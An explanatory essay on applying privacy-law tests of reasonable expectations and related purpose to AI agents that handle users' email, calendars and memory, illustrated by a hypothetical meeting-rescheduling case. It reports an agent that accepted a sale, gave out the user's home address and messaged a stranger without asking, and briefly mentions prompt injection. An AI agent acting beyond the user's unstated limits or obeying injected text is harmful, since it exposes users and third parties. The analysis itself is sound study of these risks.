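# Reasonable expectations as a standard for what AI agents may do with delegated information

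## What a user leaves unsaid when giving an agent access to information

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions in other programs, such as searching a mailbox, moving a calendar entry, sending a message or booking a table. To do this, it needs access to the person's accounts. Delegated information is whatever an agent can reach because a user gave it access in order to get something done. This usually includes email, calendars and files, along with the agent's long-term memory, a store of notes it keeps from one task to the next. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, an issue brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, observes that agents may be most valuable for tasks involving highly sensitive data, such as managing someone's email or finances or helping with health care decisions.

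Users who give an agent access to information mostly say little about what it may do with that information. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, as Grantham-Philips reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026), a buyer he didn't know turned up outside his house late at night. Muse had accepted the offer, given out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Robb had granted "always allow" permissions when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address, but he had assumed that the agent would check with him before it accepted an offer or gave the address away. A pickup address is meant for buyers, so neither the information shared nor its recipient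 was obviously inappropriate. Robb's instructions lacked a condition ("ask me first") that he had in mind but never wrote down. Such conditions are part of a user's implicit intent, which is what the user wants or would accept but has not said.

### Why instructions run out

Leaving things out is how people ordinarily give instructions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, point out that speakers rely on shared context and expect listeners to infer constraints, privacy boundaries among them. They wrote 205 scenarios in which the request looks simple and the agent can discover the hidden constraint by exploring its simulated surroundings. The best of the 16 models they tested, in early 2026, passed 48.3% of them. (The scenarios cover other unstated constraints too, such as accessibility needs, so the figure is not a privacy score.)

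Even a careful user could not practically write down who may learn what. A mailbox of 10,000 messages and an address book of 200 people make two million pairs of a message and a person who might learn its contents, without counting the different purposes for sharing it. The user also can't tell in advance which messages the task will involve because, as Berrick describes, the user sets the task and leaves the steps to the agent. If a business wants a sales projection for the next six months, the agent may decide that it needs two years of past figures and, if it can't find them, search other documents.

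Those improvised steps can disclose information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. Long-term memory prolongs the problem, because information becomes less closely connected to the reason for collecting it as the agent accumulates notes.

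Jenkins and colleagues expect that having agents ask before every step would fail the way cookie banners failed, with people clicking through out of habit. They see more promise in agents that ask only when they depart from an expected path, but leave open how large a departure should prompt a question. Such an agent would still need some way to tell which uses of information the user would expect, which is the problem that asking was meant to solve.

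Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Say Something Else* that agents cannot rely solely on users to specify what to hold back. They cite earlier findings that people overshare when they write with language models and often disagree about what is sensitive. In their example, a user who has been interviewing for another job asks an agent to draft a request for time off, and a naive agent writes to the supervisor, "I need time off for a second-round interview." The agent knew about the interview as background for the task, but the user wanted to keep it private.

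### The people involved

The user is the person the agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent (Meta, in Robb's case). A data subject is the person a piece of information is about. This is often the user, but any mailbox also contains a lot of information about other people. A third party is anyone other than the user and the provider, such as someone who once wrote to the user. The recipient is whoever the agent passes the information to. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a colleague who receives a rescheduled invitation is a third party and a recipient, and is also the data subject of whatever the user's mailbox holds about that colleague.

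Third parties rarely have a say in whether an agent can access their information. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, said that people who write to someone with a connected agent probably don't know about the agent or that it may have access to their data. The statement also shows why the provider should be treated as a separate party. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data from private messages, a purpose unrelated to any task a user had set, until the regulator secured commitments that they would not.

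### The Thursday example

A user writes to an agent: "I can't make Thursday, please rearrange my meetings." The agent can read the user's email, calendar, files and its own long-term memory. The calendar shows an appointment at a cancer clinic on Thursday. Here are six things the agent might do:

1. Offer the participants new times.
2. Search old email for their availability.
3. Tell a client that the reason for the change is a clinic visit.
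4. Tell the same to the user's manager, who already knows of the illness.
5. Explain to the other participants that a colleague cannot do Friday because of a custody hearing, which the colleague mentioned in a private email to the user.
6. Remember the diagnosis and use it weeks later, when the user asks for a comparison of travel insurance.

The request mentions only new arrangements, but there is an argument for every item on this list. People are more willing to move a meeting when they hear a good reason, and an insurance comparison that ignores a serious illness may be worthless to the person who asked for it. An assistant that followed only the literal request would therefore be a poor one, but if it could do whatever helps, it would mention a stranger's custody hearing in a scheduling email to save a round of messages.

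In Action 6, the agent has inferred the illness unless it appears elsewhere in the files. A calendar entry for a clinic doesn't establish that the user is ill, because people also go to such clinics for screening or to accompany a relative.

Privacy law classifies uses like these by purpose. The primary purpose is the one for which information was first collected or handed over, and a secondary purpose is any other purpose for which someone later uses or discloses it. *Chapter 6 APP 6 use or disclosure of personal information*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains that under Australian law an organisation may use personal information only for the primary purpose unless an exception applies. The clinic appointment went into the calendar so that the user would keep the time free and turn up. Comparing insurance policies is a secondary purpose, though that alone does not forbid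 it. The colleague's email is harder to classify because the colleague sent it to the user for one reason and the user gave the agent access to the mailbox for another. The colleague's reason is the primary purpose, since the email was first handed over for that reason.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers who study agent privacy most often draw on contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) insists that privacy does not mean secrecy or minimal flow. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom, for example, gives up no privacy.

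A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the information type and the transmission principle. The last is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the familiar case, but Nissenbaum also lists "in confidence", "with notice", "required by law" and "sell", and regards the possibilities as endless. Applied to action 3, with the clinic's own message to the user alongside for comparison, the parameters look like this:

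| Parameter | The clinic confirms the appointment | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The agent, writing for the user |
| Recipient | The user, as a patient | A client |
| Data subject | The user | The user |
| Information type | A medical appointment | The same medical appointment |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the user's care | None that the user has set |

Nissenbaum requires a description to include all five values because omitting one makes it ambiguous. "The agent disclosed a clinic visit" could describe action 3 or action 4, which differ in the recipient and what the recipient already knows. In action 5, the data subject is someone other than the user. Robb's address went to a plausible recipient, but under the wrong transmission principle.

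Once the flow is described, the analyst compares it with the norms of the setting. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results: the flow conforms to a norm, it breaches one, or there is a lacuna, meaning that no norm covers it. A finding of breach is provisional. New practices can be better than old ones, so the analyst also weighs the interests of those affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. A lacuna calls for the same evaluation. Lacunae are likely to be common here because people have only recently begun giving software access to their mailboxes. Some participants in the Valencia workshop would discard the theory because agents do not yet operate in a space with settled norms. Others thought its intuition was sound and wanted to change how people apply it.

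The Thursday example also exposes a gap in the five parameters, which describe information passing from one party to another. When the agent searches the user's old email on the user's behalf (action 2), no other participant learns anything. Action 6 may likewise involve no outside recipient until the agent types the diagnosis into an insurer's form. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, urged her to add a parameter for use, because American health and financial privacy rules refer to use so often. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded". Privacy law starts from purpose, which her five parameters leave mostly in the background.

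### What a usable specification would need

Organisations keep personal data for years and find uses for it that nobody named at the start. Privacy law judges these uses by whether the person concerned would reasonably expect them and whether the new purpose is related to the original one. Both tests apply to organisations. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agentic AI from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, states that agents are not legal entities and that responsibility stays with the organisations behind them. But it describes the risks of agents in the same terms as the two tests, warning that an agent may pursue a human-set goal by processing information in ways the person concerned may not reasonably expect, or may re-purpose information originally collected for something else.

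An organisation can take its time applying such a test to a whole class of cases, with lawyers to help, while an agent would have to apply it to a single message just before sending it. Can an agent use tests written for organisations holding personal data to decide what to do when its instructions don't cover a case?

To serve as a standard, reasonable expectations would have to specify what an agent should do exactly enough for developers to build to and test against. Researchers who test agents have settled on using sets for this. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), each scenario fixes the contents of the user's apps, a request, a recipient, a set $V_{share}$ of items that the agent's output must include and a set $V_{leak}$ of items that it must leave out. If $a$ is the output, the agent has done the task when $V_{share} \subseteq a$ and has leaked when $V_{leak} \cap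 a \neq \emptyset$. Both sets are needed because an agent that sends nothing never leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents that use mail, calendars and notes, gives each sensitive fact $f$ a set $A(f)$ of allowed recipients and counts it as a failure when $f$ reaches anyone else.

Both schemes need somebody to fill in the sets. A specification would have to settle whether the clinic visit belongs in $V_{leak}$ when the recipient is the client, and whether it does when the recipient is the manager. Whether the specification is usable depends on five criteria.

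The specification has to give an answer for each of the six actions. "It depends on the context" is true of all of them but doesn't help the agent decide. "Ask the user" counts as an answer only if the specification states when to ask, because otherwise the agent is back to asking at every step.

The agent must be able to apply the rule using what it knows, so the rule cannot depend on facts that only the user knows. For example, whether action 4 is acceptable depends on whether the manager already knows about the illness. The agent may find an email in which the user told the manager, or it may find nothing.

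The standard must be testable. Two people applying the same specification to the same case should usually reach the same verdict, or there is no way to mark an agent right or wrong. The standard must also cover uses of information that leave no trace in an outgoing message. A list of what a message may contain would catch action 3 but miss action 2.

The standard has to resist manipulation, since outsiders write much of what an agent reads. Berrick describes prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to override its safety instructions or reveal sensitive information. A simpler trick would need no technical skill. The client could reply that the office has already mentioned the hospital, then ask which one it is. A rule that relies on recipients' own claims about what they already know is easy to exploit. Providers can also weaken the standard. The ICO sees a risk that organisations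 will define their purposes broadly enough to cover every potential operation, and if the original purpose was "to assist you", almost any new purpose is related to it.

Finally, it has to be fair to people other than the user. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox is also reading what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". The colleague in action 5 wrote to one person about a custody hearing. The user may not mind if the agent mentions the hearing, so a specification built only on the user's wishes could allow that. The reasonable expectations test is at least based on the expectations of the right person, the data subject, who here is the colleague.

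## What it means to expect a use reasonably

An agent about to mention the colleague's custody hearing would have to work out what the colleague "would reasonably expect". That phrase raises four separate questions, and people who answer them differently will disagree about the disclosure even if they agree on every fact.

One question is whose expectation counts. Under most privacy laws it is the data subject's, here the colleague's. But the word "reasonably" means the test is what a reasonable person in the colleague's place would expect, so the result is the same whether the actual colleague trusts everybody or nobody.

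What counts as reasonable also depends on what this imagined person knows. Someone who has never heard of AI agents would expect only the user to read the email. Someone who knows about the agent would expect software to read it too, and someone who knows that the agent is careless with secrets might expect it to mention the hearing in a scheduling email.

The answer can also depend on whether the standard uses expectations from when the information was shared or from when the agent acts. Suppose the colleague sent the email in 2021, when hardly anyone expected an AI agent to search a friend's old mail. By the expectations of that time, nearly everything an agent does with the email is unexpected. If the standard instead uses expectations on the day the agent acts, the answer will change as people get used to agents.

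"Expect" can mean to predict something, as when a person expects rain, or to rely on something one is entitled to, as when a patient expects her doctor to keep quiet. After the news reports about Matt Robb's keyboard sale, other people who use Muse can predict that it might give a stranger their address, but they don't have to accept it. If a prediction were enough, every well-publicised misuse of information would help to justify the next one. A use can also be proper even if the person didn't predict it. A patient who has never had an operation may not know that the surgeon will write to her family doctor afterwards, but the letter is still proper.

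### How statutes use the phrase

An exception in Australian law lets an organisation use information for a secondary purpose without consent if the individual would reasonably expect that use and the purpose is related to the original one. According to the OAIC, the expectation is that of a reasonable person who is "properly informed", so a use can be acceptable even if the real person never thought about it. For example, few people think about auditors when they open an account, but the OAIC says they may reasonably expect their information to be used for normal internal business practices such as auditing and billing.

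The organisation must be able to justify its conduct, so it can't rely on the exception if it has no idea what its customers expect. If an agent had to justify its conduct in the same way, it could not mention the custody hearing merely because it had found nothing in the mailbox suggesting the colleague would object.

A person may expect an organisation to disclose some of their information but not all of it. In an example from the OAIC, someone complains to an organisation about a contractor, and the organisation investigates. The person would expect the contractor to learn enough to answer the complaint, but might not expect the organisation to pass on their home address and private contact details. In the Thursday example, the other participants need the new time, but most don't need the reason for it.

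In another of the OAIC's examples, someone who criticises an organisation in the media may reasonably expect a public reply that reveals personal information relevant to the criticism. The organisation will usually have collected that information before the criticism appeared, so the example only makes sense if later events can change what a person should expect.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) are more detailed. A business's purposes must be consistent with the reasonable expectations of the consumers whose information it collects or processes, and those expectations depend on five factors. The agency illustrates each of them:

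| Factor | What the consumer likely expects | What the consumer would not, or may not, expect |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship between the consumer and the business | A shop's website uses the consumer's information to supply what the consumer is buying | A flashlight app collects the consumer's location |
| The type, nature and amount of information | A calling app uses the contact list to reach the person the consumer selected | A phone maker uses a fingerprint for anything except unlocking the phone |
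| The source of the information and the method of collecting it | The business uses what the consumer typed into a product to provide that product | The business or its subsidiary uses the same information for a different product |
| How specific, explicit, prominent and clear the business's disclosures are | After a pop-up notice, the business uses a phone number to verify the consumer's identity at login | The business uses that number for marketing |
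| How apparent the involvement of other companies is | An online shop gives the consumer's name and address to a delivery firm | The business passes information to a service provider whose role the consumer can't see |

A flashlight app that collects location data goes outside reasonable expectations because it can work without that data. A consumer who has read about the trade in location data might well predict that a free app will collect it. The flashlight example therefore doesn't work as a prediction, even though these examples are worded as predictions ("likely expects").

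The contact list example is the closest of these to an AI agent's situation, because the consumer shares the whole list to make one call. Similarly, a user who gives an agent access to a mailbox to move Thursday's meetings expects the agent to use it for that. But a contact list is mostly information about other people, and the example considers only what the person sharing it expects, so a developer who used it as a model could overlook the colleague. The delivery example applies better to the colleague, because people expect information to reach those whose involvement they can see, and someone writing to a friend usually can't see that the friend has connected an agent.

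California also differs from Australia on timing. If a business wants to use information for another purpose, California's regulations refer to what consumers reasonably expected when the business collected it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives reasonable expectations a different role. One of its legal grounds lets an organisation process personal data without consent if it needs to do so for a legitimate interest, unless that interest is outweighed by the interests or rights of the data subject, the person the data is about. Under Recital 47, in the law's preamble, this weighing takes account of "the reasonable expectations of data subjects based on their relationship with the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller should consider whether the person could reasonably expect the processing "at the time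 and in the context of the collection". If not, the person's interests may well prevail.

A recital isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles that are. Recital 47 also makes expectation one consideration among several, so a strong enough interest might justify a use that people didn't expect. In Australia, an unexpected use falls outside the exception however useful it is, and the organisation needs another ground, such as consent. A developer could build the Australian condition into an agent more easily than the European balancing exercise, because the agent wouldn't have to weigh each interest.

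### Searches by the police

American judges have argued about reasonable expectations since the 1960s in cases about government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so courts have to decide what counts as a search.

FBI agents investigating illegal betting attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and listened to one man's half of his calls. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though, as the government pointed out, nobody had entered the booth and it was partly made of glass. Passers-by could see the caller, but someone who shuts the door and pays for the call is "surely entitled to assume" that the world will not hear it.

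Later courts took their test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion in *Katz*. Harlan required that the person had shown an actual expectation of privacy and that society was prepared to recognise it as reasonable. The first requirement concerns what the caller in fact believed, while the second sounds more like a judgement about what callers are owed.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips that the bank kept, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the numbers that a telephone subscriber dialled, which the police had obtained with a device at the phone company's offices. Lawyers call the resulting rule the third-party doctrine. Because customers could foresee that a company might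 pass on their records, the Court treated them as having agreed to bear that risk. Applied without limit, the doctrine would mean that a user who connects a mailbox to an AI provider loses any constitutional claim to keep the mailbox's contents from the police.

The Court declined to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to over seven days. The Court held that such records reveal far more than bank records do, and that a phone's owner does not really "share" them, because phones create them automatically and modern life is difficult without a phone.

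In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The data came from Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The police started with 19 users and narrowed the list until Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that there had been no search because Chatrie had given his location to Google voluntarily. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States*.

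Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, gave two main reasons why handing the data to Google hadn't ended Chatrie's expectation of privacy. First, Location History was even more revealing than the tower records in *Carpenter*. It recorded about 720 positions a day instead of 101, and could indicate which floor of a building someone was on. Second, Chatrie hadn't shared the data in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. People consulted their Location History as a private journal, for instance to remember where they had eaten two weeks earlier. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own although they are stored on Google's servers.

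Her comparison covers much of what people now let agents read, though the holding concerns only location. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that courts are more likely to protect stored material the more a user treats it as their own.

The government also argued that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google didn't explain in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precisely, or how the police might get that information.

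Kagan objected more generally to deciding "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" which data the Constitution protects. If protection depended on how many people used a feature, courts would need a threshold, and the government's lawyer said only that the case would be "much closer" at 80 per cent. Users might lose protection when a feature went out of fashion. Neither they nor the police could know where they stood in advance, "which is when the knowledge is useful". Almost everything people do on a phone also involves opting in to something, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry. She concluded that people don't give up their privacy against the government by doing ordinary things on their phones.

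In dissent, Justice Alito compared Google to the bank in *Miller*. Google had told its users that it could use their location for advertising and share it with law enforcement, so in his view Chatrie had assumed that risk. Alito attributed more knowledge to users than Kagan did, because he held Chatrie to everything Google had told them, while she considered what they learned from the prompt that got them to switch the service on.

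Alito also doubted that Kagan's rule was any easier to apply than the government's. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as phones, and a bank statement can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, yet *Miller* leaves bank records unprotected. He asked what would happen to Amazon purchases and Google searches. The majority opinion removes the need to count users or hours for location data but leaves unclear which other records are protected. WilmerHale concludes that the third-party doctrine survives but covers less and less.

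These cases limit only the government, so they don't settle how a company may use its customers' information. In *Katz* the Court said that the Fourth Amendment is not a general right to privacy, and that protecting people from one another is largely left to state law. Kagan mentioned without objecting that Google used Location History to improve its own apps. Even against the police, a reasonable expectation of privacy generally means only that they need a valid warrant, and the Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant for Chatrie's data was valid. Someone designing an agent can draw a narrower lesson from these cases, that letting a company hold information in order to get a service does not amount to agreeing that others may have it.

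### Prediction or entitlement

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would abandon the test. He asked whether reasonable expectations are the ones people actually have or the ones they should have. "In truth, nobody knows," he wrote. He thought the Court was the wrong body to decide in either case, because judges aren't equipped to find out what most Americans think and it isn't their job to enforce their own values.

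Gorsuch preferred to ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Drivers who hand their keys to a valet still own their cars, and he saw no reason to treat an electronic diary differently. The valet is quite a good model for an agent, since both get access to someone's property for a limited purpose. But ownership would do little to protect the colleague, whose email is now in somebody else's mailbox.

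Canada's Supreme Court has directly answered Gorsuch's question. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), it described the expectation of privacy as "a normative rather than a descriptive standard". The court did not want people to receive less protection because they had come to fear that someone was tapping their phones or reading their letters. It repeated the point in *R. v. Spencer* (2014), where it held that police had conducted a search when they asked an internet provider, without a warrant, for the name and address behind an online account.

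A normative standard doesn't always favour the person claiming privacy, and it doesn't guarantee that courts will agree with each other. Police flew over Tessling's house with a heat-sensing camera, and he lost because the Supreme Court of Canada held that the heat patterns revealed too little about his private life to be protected. Three years earlier, in *Kyllo v. United States*, the US Supreme Court had decided that using a thermal imager on a home was a search.

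For an AI agent, "expect" is still better read as entitlement than as prediction. If prediction were the standard, a provider could make almost any disclosure acceptable by building an agent known to make it. Predictions remain useful as evidence, because what people usually do with a calendar or a private email helps show what others can fairly count on. But somebody has to decide what people are owed, and careful judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, as they did in *Tessling* and *Kyllo*.

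### What the manager already knows

In Australian law, as the OAIC explains, passing information to someone who already has it is still a disclosure. The manager's existing knowledge of the illness in action 4 therefore does not by itself permit the agent to mention the clinic visit, but it may affect what the user would reasonably expect. How it does so depends on what else we assume a reasonable person in the user's position would know.

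If this person knows only that the agent can read the calendar and has instructions to rearrange Thursday's meetings, they would expect the manager to receive a new time. The agent can arrange that without giving a reason, so they would not expect it to mention the clinic.

If the user had told the manager about the illness and asked for help planning work around the treatment, the same message would be an ordinary update, and the user might find it odd if the agent were secretive.

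The manager might instead have heard about the illness from someone else, without the user's knowledge. A reasonable person who knew only what the user knew would be dismayed to see the agent mention the clinic. A "properly informed" person would also know that the manager had heard, but might still not expect their own agent to confirm it. If an assistant reads the manager's email, the user may be happy for the manager to know about Thursday's visit but still not expect the agent to mention it in an email.

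Finally, suppose the person knows that this agent habitually gives reasons when it moves meetings. They can now predict the message in all these cases, but they are entitled to object to it in every case except the one where the user had brought the manager into the planning.

The agent won't have all these facts. For example, it probably can't tell who else reads the manager's mail. If it must be able to justify what it discloses, as an Australian organisation must, it should send only the new time unless it finds good evidence that the user wants the manager kept informed.

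## When a new use is related to the original purpose

An agent could meet the reasonable expectations test and still use information for a purpose unrelated to the one it was shared for. To guard against this, the exception for expected uses in Australian law also requires the new purpose to be related to the original one.

The need for a second test is clearest when a company has announced a planned use. According to the OAIC, a person may reasonably expect a use that the organisation has notified them about. Notice can change what people expect, but it doesn't make developing facial recognition any more related to storing someone's photographs.

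A use can also be related to the original purpose and still surprise the person whose information it is. OIC Queensland's *QPP 6 Use and disclosure for a related purpose*, guidance for government agencies in that Australian state, gives the example of someone who hands in a lost wallet and leaves contact details. Passing those details to the wallet's owner, so that the owner can say thank you, is related to the reason the agency took them, but the finder wouldn't reasonably expect it.

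The table below adds the OAIC's example of a personnel file and an example of a cloud storage company from the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations.

| | Related to the original purpose | Unrelated to the original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | An agency uses an employee's personnel file to investigate that employee's own complaint about working conditions | A cloud storage company tells customers that it will use their files to develop facial recognition, and does so |
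| **Unexpected** | An agency gives the finder's contact details to the owner of the wallet | An AI company trains a model on private messages from people who don't know that the recipient has connected an agent |

Only the use of the personnel file passes both tests. Someone who takes "expect" to mean "be entitled to" might object that the storage company's customers never had to accept facial recognition, whatever the notice said. On that view, the reasonable expectations test already excludes facial recognition, and the related purpose test adds less. The related purpose test is still useful, because an agent can compare two purposes more easily than it can work out what people are owed.

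### How close the connection must be

Legal systems differ in how close a connection they require and in the part that expectations play.

| | How close the new purpose must be | Role of expectations | What an organisation needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Related, by "more than a tenuous link"; directly related if the information is sensitive | A separate condition | Another exception, such as consent |
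| Hong Kong | The same as the original purpose, or directly related to it | None | Express consent |
| European Union | Not incompatible with the original purpose, in light of five factors | Part of one factor | Consent, or a law that allows the use |
| California | Compatible with the context in which the business collected the information | The starting point for judging the link | Consent |

The OAIC reads "related" fairly generously. A law firm collecting a debt may ask the debtor's neighbour where the debtor is, provided it discloses nothing specific about the debt. For sensitive information, the new purpose must be closely associated with the original one, though it need not be strictly necessary to it. In the OAIC's example, a health provider decides for ethical and therapeutic reasons that they can't treat a patient, and tells another provider at the same clinic that the patient needs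 treatment. The OAIC justifies the stricter rule on the grounds that disclosure can humiliate or embarrass the person or their associates, or undermine their dignity.

Hong Kong's third data protection principle (DPP 3) allows all personal data to be used only for its original purpose or a directly related one, unless the data subject gives express and voluntary consent. In guidance on AI agents, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), warns of "function creep" because agents combine data from many sources and some providers train models on it. The regulator also addresses this part of its advice to individuals who use an agent to process personal data.

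DPP 3 would be simpler to build into an agent than the Australian rule, because the agent wouldn't have to judge expectations. But it might allow the disclosure to the wallet's owner, since thanking the finder is so closely related to returning the wallet.

European law starts from article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Where neither consent nor a specific law covers the new purpose, article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider at least five things:

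- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, in particular its relationship with the data subjects;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it is sensitive or concerns criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences for the data subjects;
- whether there are appropriate safeguards, such as encryption.

Recital 50 places the data subject's reasonable expectations under context, so here too they are only one consideration among several.

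California's section 7002(c), part of regulations in force since January 2026, compares what consumers reasonably expected when their information was collected with the other purpose the business has disclosed. Providing a service the consumer requested is strongly linked to repairing errors in that service, while cloud storage is only weakly linked to an unrelated facial recognition service. A business that can't show that the two are compatible needs consent, and it may not make that consent a condition of the service. For example, an app that finds petrol nearby can't require users to accept the sale of their location to data brokers.

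### A copied customer database

*Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, shows how the European factors work. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It corrected the fault but didn't delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who breaks into systems to report their weaknesses, accessed the data of about 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000).

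Digi had collected the data to enter into and carry out subscription contracts. It argued that the copy served the same purpose because it guaranteed access to subscribers' data until the company had corrected the errors. The authority replied that the copy was for a different purpose, testing and error correction. This mattered because the question of compatibility arises only if the purpose has changed.

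The Court assumed that the copy was for testing and error correction, because the Hungarian court had presented the facts that way. It still found a specific link between that purpose and the contracts, since errors in the subscriber database could harm the service Digi had agreed to provide. It also found that the copying did not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Nothing before the Court indicated that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed customers or that Digi lacked safeguards, but the Court left the Hungarian court to verify all this. The Court added that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

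The Hungarian court then found the copying compatible. The lawyer Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the court also reasoned that the five factors are only examples and that satisfying even one may be enough. Taken literally, this would greatly weaken the test. Encryption is a safeguard, so a storage company could develop facial recognition from its customers' photographs as long as it encrypted them. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the close link that the CJEU required.

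### How widely to describe the purpose

Digi and the authority agreed on what the company had done but disagreed on how to describe it. The main weakness of the related purpose test is that the answer depends on how someone describes the two purposes, and usually more than one description is accurate.

The user's request about Thursday could be described as "move these meetings", "manage my diary" or "help me". Suppose the clinic appointment recurs every third week and the agent decides to keep all those Thursdays free. This is clearly related to managing the diary, but only arguably related to moving this week's meetings. Using the diagnosis to compare insurance policies is related to neither, but it does help the user. Each wider description allows everything the narrower one did and more, so whoever chooses the description can decide in advance whether a new use counts as related. Providers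 have a commercial reason to choose a wide one.

Regulators usually respond by insisting on specific purposes. In the *Key concepts* chapter of its guidelines, the OAIC considers "for the functions of the entity" too broad but accepts "resolve a complaint" or "provide a particular banking service". The CJEU requires organisations to identify their purposes by the time they collect the data, and to state them clearly.

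These rules exclude "help me" but not "manage my diary", which is about as specific as a particular banking service. The OAIC adds that organisations should read an ambiguous purpose narrowly, which favours reading this one as "move these meetings". The agent may still do things related to moving the meetings, so the user loses less from a narrow reading than it might seem. But people can disagree about whether keeping future Thursdays free counts as related.

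A firmer basis is what the person was doing when they shared the information. According to the OAIC, if someone provides information to buy a product or receive a service, that is the primary purpose even if the organisation has others in mind. If a user asks an agent to rearrange some meetings, that would therefore remain the primary purpose even if the provider states that it uses data "to assist you". Agents are well placed to follow this rule because the user states a new purpose with each request, whereas a bank's customer might fill in one form and never mention the purpose again.

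However, the user's request can't establish the purpose of information that came from other people. The colleague who wrote about a custody hearing, for example, wasn't doing so to help the user manage a diary. When nobody has stated a purpose, OIC Queensland tells agencies to work it out from the information itself, its source, the context in which they collected it, what they then did with it, and any laws or policies behind the collection.

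An agent can use some of this evidence, because it can read the colleague's email and the surrounding messages. If the colleague was explaining why Friday was impossible, telling the other participants that Friday won't work is related to that purpose. If the colleague was confiding in a friend, it probably isn't. The organisation's later use of the information is riskier evidence, because a provider that had always searched mailboxes for marketing could cite that practice to show what the mailboxes were for.

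Some messages may have no primary purpose. The OAIC accepts that this can happen when an organisation has to keep personal information it never asked for. Mailboxes contain plenty of unsolicited mail, and a new use of a message can't be related to its primary purpose if it has none.

Stricter rules for sensitive information limit the harm from describing a purpose broadly. Even if the purpose is "manage my diary", comparing insurance policies isn't directly related to it. But these rules apply only to listed kinds of information. Australia's list includes health information, criminal records, religious beliefs and union membership. It doesn't include family court proceedings, so only the ordinary test applies to the custody hearing, although disclosing it could cause the humiliation that the OAIC wants to prevent.

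The clinic appointment is closer to the listed types of sensitive information, but it may not count as one. The OAIC treats information as sensitive if it "clearly implies" a listed matter, and explains that a surname alone doesn't clearly indicate someone's ethnic origin. An appointment at a cancer clinic suggests more about the user's health than a surname does about ethnic origin, though the user may only be accompanying a relative.

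The ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive information even when their purpose doesn't involve any, and wants organisations to assess this possibility. A cautious developer would apply the stricter rule to the inference as well as to the calendar entry. Australian law supports this approach, because it counts an opinion about someone as personal information whether or not the opinion is true. If an agent wrongly concludes that the user has cancer, the user would still want it to protect that conclusion.

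An agent could reasonably combine these replies by taking the user's purpose from the request, interpreting that purpose narrowly, and judging uses of other people's information by why they shared it. But even the narrowest description of the user's purpose doesn't rule out action 3, because telling the client about the clinic may well persuade them to accept a new time, which serves the purpose of moving the meetings.

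### Only as much as the purpose needs

A separate limit on amount deals with action 3. In the OAIC's example of the complaint about a contractor, the organisation's purpose is permitted, but it should still disclose only the minimum the contractor needs to respond. OIC Queensland applies the limit regardless of what the person reasonably expects, so it still protects people who are used to organisations passing on whole files.

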